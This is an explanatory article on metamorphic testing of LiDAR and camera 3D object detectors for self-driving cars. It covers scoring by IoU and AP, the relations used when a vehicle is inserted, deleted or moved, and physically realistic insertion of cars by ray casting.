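# Metamorphic testing of 3D object detectors for self-driving cars: how traffic scenes are edited and kept realistic

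## What is metamorphic testing, and why use it on 3D object detectors?

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on two or more related inputs, instead of checking each output against a known right answer. A 3D object detector locates the vehicles around a self-driving car. To test it, a tester takes sensor data recorded on a real street with four other cars and adds a fifth car on the road 20 m ahead, where it hides none of the others. The detector runs once on the recorded scene and once on the edited scene. In the second run, it should report every car it reported in the first, plus the new one. If any of these cars is missing, the test fails. This check doesn't require anyone to label the scene by hand.

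*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2022) divides a typical driving system into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. The detector is part of perception. The planning module uses perception's output, so it may plan a path without accounting for a car that the detector misses. Some systems combine perception, planning and control in a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Much of the early testing work dealt with these networks.

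### The oracle problem

A test oracle is the person or thing that decides whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The paper notes that a human has to judge when there is no automatic oracle.

The ground truth for testing a 3D object detector usually comes from human annotators, who draw a box around every object in the scene. The work is slow, partly because much of it is done in a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a LiDAR (a laser scanner) records in one sweep. Annotators have to keep turning a point cloud around to label it, whereas they can label a photograph from one view. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a project that labelled individual points, reported labelling times of 4.5 hours for a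 residential tile of 100 m by 100 m, 1.5 hours for a stretch of highway, and over 1,700 hours for the whole dataset.

Drawing boxes is faster than labelling points, but it still takes a long time. *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026) describes a current workflow in which the annotator sketches a rough box, adjusts it in three flat projections of the point cloud, then checks it against the camera image. Sixteen people drew and revised the boxes, and four more checked them. With the image-based tool in *ToosiCubix* (2025), where annotators click on parts such as a rear wheel, one vehicle took 70 seconds on average in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) counted an average of 20 vehicles per labelled frame in their recordings from Boston and Singapore. At 70 seconds each, the vehicles in one frame would take about 23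 minutes, and those in the dataset's 40,000 labelled frames more than 15,000 hours. This estimate is rough because the nuScenes annotators used other tools, and it leaves out the driving needed to collect the scenes.

### Source tests and follow-up tests

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose outputs are hard to check. Chen and colleagues observed that testers usually set aside a test once the program has passed it, even though it can be used to create new tests. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path of length 34 from a to c is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from c to a must have the same length, so the tester can swap the ends and run the program again. The tester can also split the returned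 path at an intermediate point and run the program on each part. The two lengths must add up to 34.

The standard illustration uses the sine function. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, about −8.858, and compares the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the program has a fault.

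In this example, x = 12 is the source test and x = π − 12 is the follow-up test. The rule connecting them is a metamorphic relation, meaning a relation among several inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. Testers use the input part of the relation (replace x with π − x) to make the follow-up test, and the output part (the two sines are equal) to check the results. Unlike an ordinary assertion in program code, which must hold within each run, a metamorphic relation links separate runs.

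The output half of a metamorphic relation can be looser than an equality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword should never increase the number of results. Their query "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. The relation for the inserted car is also looser, since the detector should return the old detections plus one.

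Passing a metamorphic test proves little. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x, and a check for consistency alone will not reveal that a detector misses the same parked car in both the recorded and the edited scene. Inserting a car makes a stronger test, because the tester chose the car's position, size and heading and so knows its correct box without asking an annotator. One recorded scene can also yield many follow-up tests, with the car at 20 m, at 40 m, turned sideways or half hidden behind a van.

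### What the sensors record and what the detector returns

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. The delay gives the distance to whatever the pulse hit, and the distance and beam direction together give one point in space. The unit that Caesar and colleagues mounted on their cars has 32 beams stacked vertically and turns 20 times a second. It records up to 1.4 million points per second at a range of at most 70 m, with an accuracy of about 2 cm.

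Despite those numbers, a distant car may return only a few rows of points. The 32 beams span 40 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spread, neighbouring beams are about 45 cm apart at a distance of 20 m, so three or four rows of points land on the rear of a car 1.5 m tall. At 40 m, only one or two do. In nuScenes, an object 3 m away can contain as many as 12,000 points, and an object 80 m away no more than about 100. Anyone who inserts a car into a point cloud has to reproduce this drop in points with distance.

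A camera records a dense grid of coloured pixels, 1600 by 900 in each of the six nuScenes cameras, but does not measure distance. Colour and texture make it easier to tell what an object is, though locating it in 3D from an image alone is hard. Cameras are also sensitive to shadows and glare, which affect LiDAR much less. Because the two sensors complement each other, many detectors combine them.

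A 3D object detector takes one or both kinds of data and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position (x, y, z), a length, a width, a height and a heading, which is the angle to which the object is turned on the road. A box could in principle also tilt forwards or sideways, but *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that practitioners in autonomous driving usually leave those two angles out. Each box also has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score.

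### How to score a box

A detector's box rarely matches the true one exactly, so a tester needs a rule for what counts as close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Viewed from above, the true box of a car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 8 m². If the detector returns a box of the right size and heading but 1 m too far forward, the two boxes overlap on 3 m by 2 m, or 6 m². Together they cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 6/10 = 0.60. If the detector's box is also 0.5 m too far to one side, the overlap shrinks to 3 m by 1.5 m, or 4.5 m², the combined area grows to 11.5 m², and the IoU drops to 4.5/11.5 = 0.39.

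With a threshold of 0.5, the first box passes and the second fails. Gao and colleagues use that threshold, and so does *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which computes the overlap in bird's-eye view, as above. A half-metre error to the side can decide the result even though the detector found the car, so Gao and colleagues count a box that overlaps the true one too little as a localisation failure. They count an object as missed only when no box overlaps the true one at all.

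The result also depends on whether IoU is measured in bird's-eye view or by volume. If both boxes are 1.5 m tall and the detector's first box is also 0.3 m too high, the bird's-eye IoU is still 0.60, but the IoU by volume is 7.2/16.8 = 0.43, so the same output passes the first test and fails the second.

Testers rate a detector over a whole dataset by its average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes of lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a dataset holds four cars and the detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/2 and 3/4 at a recall of 3/4, and the detector never finds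 the fourth car. Gao and colleagues follow KITTI's convention. At each of 40 evenly spaced recall levels, they take the best precision available at that recall or a higher one, then average the 40 values. In this example, AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0)/40 ≈ 0.69.

The nuScenes benchmark keeps AP but replaces IoU with the distance on the ground between the centres of the detection and the real object. Caesar and colleagues count a match when this distance is within a set limit, and average the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. They chose distance because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that even a slight shift brings the IoU to zero. The protocol is still in use, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) also supports it because sparse LiDAR data is often not enough to estimate an object's size exactly. The box that scored 0.39 lies 1.12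 m from the true centre, so it counts as a match at 2 m and 4 m but not at 0.5 m or 1 m. AP figures from tests that match boxes differently are therefore not comparable.

All these scores measure detections against the ground truth, which is sometimes wrong. A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 ms to complete a sweep, and a car at highway speed travels 3 m in that time, yet datasets assign every box in the sweep to a single moment. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 m in the datasets they examined, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. If the annotation for the 4 m car were off by 2.5 m along the road, a perfect detection would have an IoU of 3/13 = 0.23 and count as an error. Such mistakes affected benchmark scores by more than a new method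 usually improves on the previous best.

Automatic labelling has not removed the problem either. *AmodalBox* (2026) needs only about 50 hours on four graphics processors to annotate the training part of nuScenes, but it reached a mean AP of just 31.4 out of 100 on 50 of those scenes. When a test inserts a car into a scene, by contrast, the correct box follows from the geometry of the edit.

### From whole images to single vehicles

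The first metamorphic tests of driving networks edited the entire image. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which applies nine image transformations, including brightness, contrast, blur, rotation, fog and rain, to the input of end-to-end networks that output a steering angle. The relation is that the car should steer much the same way in fog as in clear air. Requiring identical angles would raise many false alarms, so they allowed a tolerance. The squared difference between the angle on the edited image and the labelled angle may be at most λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images. Because it compares against the labelled angle, this version of the relation still needs labels.

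The number of errors reported depends heavily on λ. Across three networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, DeepTest reported 6,133 errors in rain at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. In fog it reported 4,448 at λ = 5, 4,112 of them from one network. Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 errors reported at their chosen settings and judged 130 to be false alarms.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's images made it difficult to tell a flaw in the network from a flaw in the test, because the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke and the rain like lines drawn over the image. They instead trained a generative adversarial network on snow and rain from YouTube videos. In this kind of system, one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They used it to turn fine-weather footage into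 bad-weather footage, then compared the steering angles that three driving networks produced for the two versions. When differences of up to 10 degrees were allowed, the three networks failed on 5,279, 710 and 656 images in rain.

The first network's count stayed at exactly 5,279 when the permitted difference in steering angle rose to 40 degrees. Even with the better pictures, the steering angles alone cannot show whether that network makes large steering errors in rain or on anything this image generator produces.

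A steering angle gives little evidence of what a network has detected. On a straight road, it cannot show that the network overlooked a parked van. Changing the weather also leaves the traffic unchanged, so these tests did not cover how the network responds when another car is present. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) moved on to single objects with a tool that cuts them out of photographs, pastes them into other photographs and tests 2D image detectors on the result. *LiRTest* applied metamorphic testing to point clouds, using geometric and weather operators. Other testers added stray points away from the road and found that Baidu's Apollo driving software missed obstacles on the road. Gao and colleagues then inserted cars into an image and its matching point cloud together, and Guo and colleagues now insert, delete, move, turn and resize vehicles in scenes that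 several cars record at once. The last two tools check the 3D boxes that detectors output, so a failure can be traced to a particular vehicle at a particular place.

Researchers also still edit whole scenes, now with newer generative models. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) edits scenes to cover the road with snow or narrow the lane.

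The complaint about DeepTest's fog applies even more to edits of single vehicles, because there are more ways to get a car wrong. Gao and colleagues mention that insertion methods without physical constraints can leave cars hanging in the air, and argue that a test's realism directly affects the value of the errors it finds. If a detector ignores a car floating 2 m above the road, its developers learn almost nothing about how it will behave in traffic. Newer generators still produce some unrealistic tests. In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 generated follow-up tests and found most of them realistic, but they described one, with an added roadside light, as blurry and unnaturally smooth. Testers also use statistical measures of realism, such as Fréchet distances between real and edited data.

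In a point cloud the mistakes can be harder to spot by eye. A real car 20 m ahead blocks the laser, so the road and walls directly behind it return no points. If the tester adds a car's points without deleting the ones behind it, the laser appears to pass through the car, which no LiDAR would record. A detector that misses this car may not be faulty. Mistakes can also make a test pass when it should fail. For example, a car inserted at 60 m with the dense points of a car at 10 m is much easier to detect than a real car at 60 m.

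## What should hold between the detector's outputs before and after an edit?

A metamorphic relation for a 3D object detector is a rule for how the detector's list of boxes may change when a tester edits the scene. The simplest relations are for edits that should leave the boxes unchanged.

### Stray points that should make no difference

In 2018, Zhou and Sun tried such an edit on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo uses a detailed map to find the drivable area around the car, called the region of interest. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* documentation, a filter processes the LiDAR points outside this region to remove background objects. A neural network then identifies obstacles among the remaining points, and a further step draws a box around each one. If the filter works, points added outside the region should not affect the obstacles found inside it.

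Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo reports for a recorded frame, and O′ the set it reports for the same frame with a few stray points added outside the region. The stray points stand for sensor noise or small particles in the air. Zhou and Sun's relation is O ⊆ O′, so every obstacle in O must also be in O′. In their extreme example, an insect 100 m away should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car. O′ may contain extra obstacles, so only a missing obstacle violates the relation.

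Zhou and Sun tested Apollo on point clouds that Baidu's engineers had recorded one morning in September 2017. They ran three series of tests, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 points per frame. They placed the points at random outside the region, within the range of heights already in the frame, and gave each a random reflected intensity. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 more was an increase of less than 1%. For each series they drew 1,000 frames at random and ran Apollo on each frame with and without the added points.

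At least one obstacle vanished in 2.7% of the 1,000 pairs with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000. In one frame, Apollo lost a pedestrian after just 10 points were added. In another, it lost three cars after 1,000 were added. The failures affected all four of Apollo's obstacle types (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects), and cars had the highest error rate.

These figures come from comparing the number of obstacles in O and O′, which was easier to program than comparing the sets themselves, because comparing sets requires matching boxes between the two outputs. If O ⊆ O′ holds, O′ has at least as many obstacles as O, so a drop in the count proves that the relation is broken. But counting can miss violations. If the noise makes the detector miss a pedestrian and report a false obstacle elsewhere, the count stays the same and the test passes. The true violation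 rates may therefore be higher than the reported ones.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to the Apollo team on March 10, 2018. Nine days later the team confirmed it, replying "It might happen", and suggested fine-tuning the network with data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data). The team thus treated the problem as a gap in the network's training, but the test ran the filter, the network and the box-drawing step together, so one cannot tell from the violation rates alone which of them let the stray points have an effect.

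Very small edits can still reduce the performance of newer detectors. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* presents SORBET, a testing framework that makes subtle changes to point clouds. In tests on five detection models, including one from Apollo, removing only two points could noticeably reduce detection performance.

### Inserting and deleting a vehicle

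When a tester inserts or deletes a car, the correct output changes, so the metamorphic relation must define the expected change. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes MetaLiDAR, an early tool for LiDAR detectors, which has one relation for inserting an object, one for deleting an object and one for affine transformations, such as moving, turning and resizing.

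The most cautious insertion relation ignores the inserted object. MetaOD, the image-testing tool in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, removes the detection of the new object from the second output and requires the rest to be equivalent to the first output. Let D be the detector's list of boxes for the recorded scene and D′ its list for the edited scene. If n is the detection of the new object, the relation is

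D′ \ {n} = D,

where the backslash means "without". In one traffic photograph, a detector stopped recognising a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD pasted in another vehicle. MetaOD's developers, Wang and Su, left out the inserted object because a pasted object that blends badly with its background can itself mislead a detector. They also placed it where it did not overlap any existing object, so that it had no obvious reason to affect the other detections.

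MetaOD's relation cannot reveal that a detector has missed the inserted car. The relation that Gao and colleagues use in MultiTest can. If g is the correct box of the inserted car, which the tester knows from the edit, they require

D′ = D ∪ {g},

meaning the old detections plus the new box. Guo and colleagues use the same relation for scenes recorded by several vehicles, and add one for deletion:

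D′ = D \ {g},

where g is now the box of the deleted car. After a deletion, the detector should report all the cars it reported before except the one that has gone. The price of these stronger relations is that a badly rendered edit can make a sound detector fail.

Both relations are also unreliable when one vehicle hides another. An inserted van may cover a parked car so completely that no detector could find it, yet D still contains the car. After every insertion, Gao and colleagues calculate how much of each existing object is hidden, and they exclude from the evaluation any object that is more than 90% hidden.

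Deletion has the opposite problem, because it can reveal an object that was hidden. Suppose a van hides most of a car, and the detector reports only the van. The tester deletes the van and fills in what was behind it, including the car. A good detector should now report the car, but D \ {g} is empty, so the relation counts this correct detection as a failure. A one-sided relation like Zhou and Sun's, D \ {g} ⊆ D′, would avoid the false alarm, but it would also miss any false detection that the edit caused. If the tester has a label for the hidden car, they can keep the two-sided check by comparing D′ with the labels.

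### Moving, turning and resizing a vehicle

Guo and colleagues treat moving, turning and resizing as a deletion followed by an insertion. The relations for these edits therefore follow from the two above. Deleting a car with box g leaves D \ {g}. Inserting the altered car with box g′ then gives

D′ = (D \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

For a move, g′ has a new position but the same size and heading. For a turn, only the heading changes. For a resize, the length, width and height change, and the centre may need to move up or down to keep the wheels on the road.

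An invented scene has three cars, A, B and C, each 4 m long and 2 m wide and parallel to the road. Positions are in metres forwards and then to the left of the LiDAR. The detector's boxes are exactly right, with A at (10, 3.5), B at (18, 0) and C at (30, −3.5). The tester moves B forwards by 6 m. No car hides another before or after the move, so the detector should return A and C where they were and B at (24, 0). The last two columns of the table give an imagined output for the edited scene and its IoU with the expected boxes in bird's-eye view.

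| Car | Recorded scene | Expected after the move | Returned after the move | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3.5) | (10, 3.5) | (10.1, 3.5) | 0.95 |
| B | (18, 0) | (24, 0) | (24.5, 0.2) | 0.65 |
| C | (30, −3.5) | (30, −3.5) | (31.6, −3.5) | 0.43 |

If the tester instead turned B by 20 degrees, its expected box would stay at (18, 0) with a heading of 20 degrees. If the tester made B 10% longer and wider, the expected box would be 4.4 m by 2.2 m. In both cases, the boxes for A and C should stay the same.

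*TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors on images, defines the relation for a move differently. When it changes a light's position or state, the new detection should equal the old one with the same change applied. This gives a different result from Guo and colleagues' version when the first detection was slightly off. If the detector had put B at 18.3 m instead of 18 m, TigAug's version would place the expected box at 24.3 m, while Guo and colleagues' would place it at 24 m, the true position. TigAug's version checks whether the detector's response is consistent, and Guo and colleagues' also checks whether it is accurate.

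### How much difference to allow

Strict equality fails for all three cars in the table, including A, whose box moved by only 10 cm. A detector's boxes often shift slightly from one input to the next, so almost every test could fail under strict equality. Gao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both reject it for this reason. The backslash in the deletion relation also needs some tolerance. A car's detected box rarely matches its correct box exactly, so a tester has to find the detection that overlaps the deleted car and remove it.

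As *DeepTest* notes for steering angles, a test with too much tolerance misses real errors. For detectors, the usual solution is to compare the two outputs by AP, with the expected boxes as the ground truth. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, A and B match in the example but C does not. If the detector is most confident about A and least confident about C, AP under KITTI's convention is 26/40 = 0.65, and the low score is entirely due to C, a car the tester did not edit.

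Wang and Su count two outputs as equal only if the mean AP over all object classes is 100%. This allows small shifts in the boxes but no missing object. When they checked the failures by hand, they found only objects that the detector had missed or had reported where there was none, and no objects with the wrong class or a badly sized box. Gao et al. and Guo et al. also base their tolerance on AP. In their experiments, they report AP over whole sets of edited scenes and count individual errors, such as missed cars, separately.

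Some errors don't lower AP, though. Suppose the detector correctly returns all three expected boxes and adds a fourth where there is no car. If this false box has the lowest confidence of the four, it enters the calculation only after every real car has been found, so AP is still 1 and the output would meet even MetaOD's 100% requirement. If the false box has the second-highest confidence, AP falls to about 0.83. Gao and colleagues catch more of these errors by separately counting false detections with confidence above 0.5.

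The IoU threshold of 0.5 also weakens the relations for turning and resizing, because a detector can ignore these edits, return the old box and still pass. Guo and colleagues turn a car by 5 to 30 degrees and change each of its dimensions by at most 10%. For a car of 4 m by 2 m, the old box has a bird's-eye IoU with the correct one of 0.62 after a 30-degree turn, 0.83 after the car becomes 10% longer and wider, and 0.60 after it moves forwards by 1 m. All three values exceed the threshold. These small edits can show that a detector loses a car after it turns or changes size, but they barely test whether the box follows the change. Testing that would require comparing headings and dimensions directly, or raising the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

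### The detector's earlier output or the dataset's labels?

In the relations above, D is the detector's own output for the recorded scene, so the tests need no labels. MetaOD, for example, treats the detections in the original photograph as the ground truth for the edited one, and can therefore use any photograph.

In practice, the two tools for 3D scenes replace D with boxes drawn by annotators. For each recorded scene, the test-generation algorithm of Gao and colleagues loads the dataset's labels, adds the label of the inserted car, and looks for errors by comparing the detector's output with this list. Guo and colleagues' algorithm also starts from the dataset's labels and updates them after each edit.

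The choice affects which outputs count as errors. The table shows four things that can happen to an object the tester did not edit.

| Recorded scene | Edited scene | Compared with the detector's earlier output | Compared with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a real car | Misses it | Failure | Error |
| Misses a real car | Misses it again | Pass | Error |
| Misses a real car | Finds it | Failure | Correct |
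| Reports a car that is not there | No longer reports it | Failure | Correct |

In the last two rows, the detector's answer improves after the edit, yet the relation as written counts a failure. The failure does reveal an error, but in the first output. The last row also matters for the Apollo experiment, because Zhou and Sun compared only Apollo's own outputs, so some of the obstacles that vanished may never have existed. Even in those cases, Apollo gave a wrong answer for one of the two frames.

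The second row shows the main advantage of labels: they reveal a car that the detector misses both before and after the edit. They also make the error counts harder to interpret, because the cars missed in the edited scene may include some that the detector had already missed in the recorded scene. Gao and colleagues also report how far AP falls from the original scenes to the edited ones, which is a better measure of the edits' effect.

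Gao and colleagues write that their relation makes it possible to check results without manual annotation. Nobody has to draw a box around the inserted car or relabel the other cars in the edited scenes, but the recorded scenes must already have labels. Gao and colleagues take theirs from KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled pairs of images and point clouds. One of the two datasets that Guo and colleagues use has 240,000 labelled boxes. Guo and colleagues also need the boxes to edit the scenes. Before inserting a car, their tool checks that the car will not overlap any labelled vehicle, and it deletes a car by removing the points inside its labelled box.

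These methods still need labels, but they produce more tests from each labelled frame. Labelling one nuScenes frame takes 23 minutes by a rough estimate, so ten follow-up tests made from that frame would require about 2.3 minutes of labelling each. A company with millions of unlabelled frames from its own cars could not use the current tools on them. It could replace the labels with the detector's own boxes, as MetaOD does, but the failures in the last two rows of the table would return. Deletion would also become less reliable, because a slightly misplaced box would leave some of the car's points behind.

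### Relations proposed by language models

People wrote all the relations described so far, but several research groups have asked large language models to propose new ones. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for eight relations for a perception program that detects objects in images and point clouds. One was that the program should detect any synthetic object added to the scene. This covers only half of Gao and colleagues' insertion relation, which also requires the existing detections to stay the same.

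Other proposals were too vague to program. One was that sensor noise should "predictably degrade performance without drastic errors", but it did not specify how much degradation is acceptable. Another was that changing the density of a point cloud should not fundamentally change which objects the detector identifies. This is reasonable for a car at 10 m, but a car at 40 m may have only one or two rows of points, and thinning the cloud could remove them all. The relation would need a limit on distance or on the number of points left.

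Human experts gave the eight relations an average of 2.1 out of 3 for correctness. A version of GPT-4 set up as an evaluator gave all eight full marks using the same criteria. The experts attributed their lower scores for the study's three AI-based systems to vague output relations and some inaccuracies. A tester who let the same model write and approve the relations would have missed these problems.

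Language models do better when they have a text to work from. *AutoMT* uses them to turn traffic rules into relations about driving. For example, a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light. Three experts in metamorphic testing reviewed the results for 38 German and 72 Californian rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that the relation matched the rule in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. Some relations held only under certain conditions, such as one that required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases by choosing recorded scenes that fit the relation. However, its relations concern speed and steering, and traffic rules do not specify where a detector should put its boxes.

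*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, reaches a similar conclusion. In one study it covers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed relations for 37 software systems. Many were correct, including some that human testers had overlooked, but a considerable number sounded plausible and were wrong. Another group, working with the driving simulator CARLA, got fewer invalid proposals by giving the model fixed patterns to fill in and having experts review the results. Much of this evidence comes from models several generations old, so current ones may well make fewer mistakes. An incorrect relation is still a problem because it can cause a false alarm each time a correct detector violates it.

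## How is a vehicle inserted into a LiDAR scan so that it obeys physics?

An inserted car is a fair test only if a real LiDAR could have recorded its points. MultiTest, a tool by Gao and colleagues, therefore computes the points from a 3D model of a car. It finds the road in the recorded scan, picks a free spot on it, simulates the laser beams that would hit a car there, and deletes the recorded points that the car would hide. V2XGen, a tool by Guo and colleagues, follows much the same steps for each vehicle that recorded the scene.

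### Finding the road

A point cloud doesn't mark which points belong to the road. A simple way to find them is to fit a plane. The RANSAC algorithm picks three points at random, computes the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the most nearby points, which in a street scan is usually the road. *TauLiM* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier insertion tool for LiDAR data alone. Its three modules configure the point cloud, filter coordinates and insert the object. According to Gao and colleagues, the tool samples positions from a fitted plane.

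A plane fitted to the road extends past the road's edges, so pavements and median strips a few centimetres higher can count as road too. A plane also can't match a road whose slope changes. If a road starts to climb at 2% from 20 m ahead, its surface at 40 m is 40 cm above a plane fitted to the nearer part. A car placed on the plane there would have more than half of each wheel underground.

*LiDAR-Aug* (Fang, Zuo and colleagues, 2021) refined the plane method to insert objects into scans that enlarge a detector's training data. It divided the ground into 1 m by 1 m squares. A square could hold an object only if its points differed in height by less than 10 cm and their mean height was within 10 cm of the fitted plane. This test rejects bushes and walls but accepts a flat pavement 8 cm above the road. It also rejects squares on the climbing road from 25 m onwards, where the road is at least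 10 cm above the plane.

MultiTest instead uses semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives each point a class, such as road, pavement or building. Gao and colleagues use a network called CENet and keep only the points it labels as road. They report that it finds the road accurately even at junctions, where plane fitting put cars in invalid places. However, the installation notes in MultiTest's *replication package* list CENet as optional, so two groups using the tool may place cars by different rules.

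MultiTest then joins the road points into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and samples positions from the mesh. Sampling the points themselves would favour places near the LiDAR, where road points are densest according to the project's page on *pose estimation*, and would rarely test a distant car. For a LiDAR 1.7 m above a flat road, with beams 0.43° apart vertically, neighbouring rings of road points are about 45 cm apart at a distance of 10 m and about 7 m apart at 40 m. The points within each ring also spread out with distance, so a square metre of road at 10 m holds about 60 times as many points as one at 40 m.

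### Choosing a free place

In MultiTest, a pose is a position (x, y, z) and a heading. A position on the mesh already includes the height of the road. Guo and colleagues also compute the height from x and y, which keeps a car on the ground when they move it. Fang and colleagues use the mean height of the points in the chosen square, which follows a slope better than a single plane for the whole scene.

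Fang and colleagues draw the vehicle's heading at random from the labels of real objects. This works well on a straight road, since most labelled cars point along the road, but at a bend or a junction, a heading from another scene can leave the car pointing across its lane. Gao and colleagues count a car with an incorrect heading as an invalid test, just like a car placed off the road. But a mesh of the road surface doesn't include the direction of traffic, so a car could still face the wrong way in its lane. That error matters less than a physical one, because real cars do sometimes face the wrong way and a detector should find them.

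The car also needs free space. Gao and colleagues compute the smallest box around the car and reject the pose if the box contains points from other objects. This detects a collision with a wall, which usually has no label, but it can miss a collision with the far half of a parked van, which returns few or no points because the near half blocks the laser. Guo and colleagues instead check the car's box against the labelled boxes, which detects the collision with the van. A tester who has labels can run both checks.

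New objects can also collide with each other. Fang and colleagues generate ten cars and ten pedestrians per scan, compute the IoU of every pair of new boxes, and remove the box with the largest total overlap. They repeat this until no boxes overlap. If box B overlaps A and C, but A and C don't overlap each other, this method removes only B, whereas deleting every overlapping box would remove all three.

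MultiTest adds fewer cars, at most three per scene in the main experiments, and tries up to five poses for each. In a separate trial on 50 KITTI scenes, with up to ten tries per car, Gao and colleagues could insert one car in 70% to 92% of the scenes and six cars in only 12% to 30%, depending on the detector. Busy city streets were the hardest to add cars to. Some insertions failed for lack of room, and others because MultiTest discards a car that doesn't make the scene harder for the detector.

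### Simulating the laser beams

Once the car has a pose, ray casting computes where each laser beam first hits it. A beam starts at the LiDAR's position o and runs in a direction r, so every point on it is o + t·r, where t is the distance travelled. The program finds the smallest t at which the beam meets one of the triangles that form the car's surface, and adds that point to the scan. Beams that miss the car add no points. Gao and colleagues use the ray caster in Open3D, a free software library for 3D data.

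The virtual LiDAR must have the same beams, field of view, resolution and mounting as the LiDAR that recorded the scene. For example, beams from a LiDAR mounted 1.7 m above the road can hit the roof of a car 1.5 m tall, but beams from one mounted at 1.2 m cannot.

Gao and colleagues copy the settings of KITTI's LiDAR, the Velodyne HDL-64E. The data sheet *HDL-64E S3* (2019) lists 64 beams over 26.9° vertically, about 0.43° apart on average. The horizontal spacing depends on how fast the unit turns, because it sends out data at a constant rate. *HDL-64E Datasheet* gives a horizontal spacing of 0.08°, which applies at the slowest speed, 5 turns per second. At the default speed of 10 turns per second, listed in Velodyne's *HDL-64E User's Manual*, the spacing is about 0.17°.

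These two angles determine how many points a car should have. At a distance d, beams separated by an angle α are d × tan α apart. At 10 m, that is 3.0 cm horizontally and 7.5 cm vertically. About 60 columns and 20 rows of beams hit the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, producing about 1,200 points. The table repeats the calculation for two greater distances, assuming the rear faces the LiDAR and every pulse returns.

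| Distance | Horizontal spacing | Vertical spacing | Columns × rows | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.0 cm | 7.5 cm | 60 × 20 | about 1,200 |
| 20 m | 5.9 cm | 15 cm | 30 × 10 | about 300 |
| 40 m | 11.9 cm | 30 cm | 15 × 5 | about 75 |

Each doubling of the distance halves both the columns and the rows, so the number of points falls to a quarter.

Copying a scanned car from one place to another breaks this pattern. If a tester copies a car with 1,200 points from 10 m to 40 m away, the copy has 16 times as many points as a real car there. Its rows of points are still 7.5 cm apart, but the beams at 40 m are 30 cm apart, so about three in every four rows lie where the LiDAR has no beam. A car copied from 40 m to 10 m has too few points, 75 instead of 1,200.

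The copy can also show the wrong side of the car. When a car is ahead in the lane to the left, the LiDAR records its rear and right side. If those points are copied into the lane to the right, they still show the right side, which the car's own body would block from the laser. A real scan would record the rear and left side.

Many developers paste scanned objects into other scans to enlarge their training data. In *Point Cloud Recombination*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) argue that unrealistic examples may be acceptable in training, but validation needs data that a real sensor could have produced. They also reuse scanned objects, but insert each one only at the distance from the sensor at which they measured it. They can move it along a circle around the sensor, as long as the same side keeps facing the sensor.

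The vertical spacing of the beams also needs care, because many LiDARs don't spread them evenly. Guo and colleagues simulate Velodyne's VLP-32 for one of their datasets. Velodyne's *ULTRA Puck* (2019), the data sheet for the VLP-32C, lists 32 beams over 40°, with a smallest gap of 0.33°. If the beams were evenly spaced, only one or two rows of points would land on the rear of a car at 40 m, but about six do where the real beams are closest together. The HDL-64E is also uneven, with half of its beams 1/3° apart and half 1/2° apart, so the figures in the table are averages.

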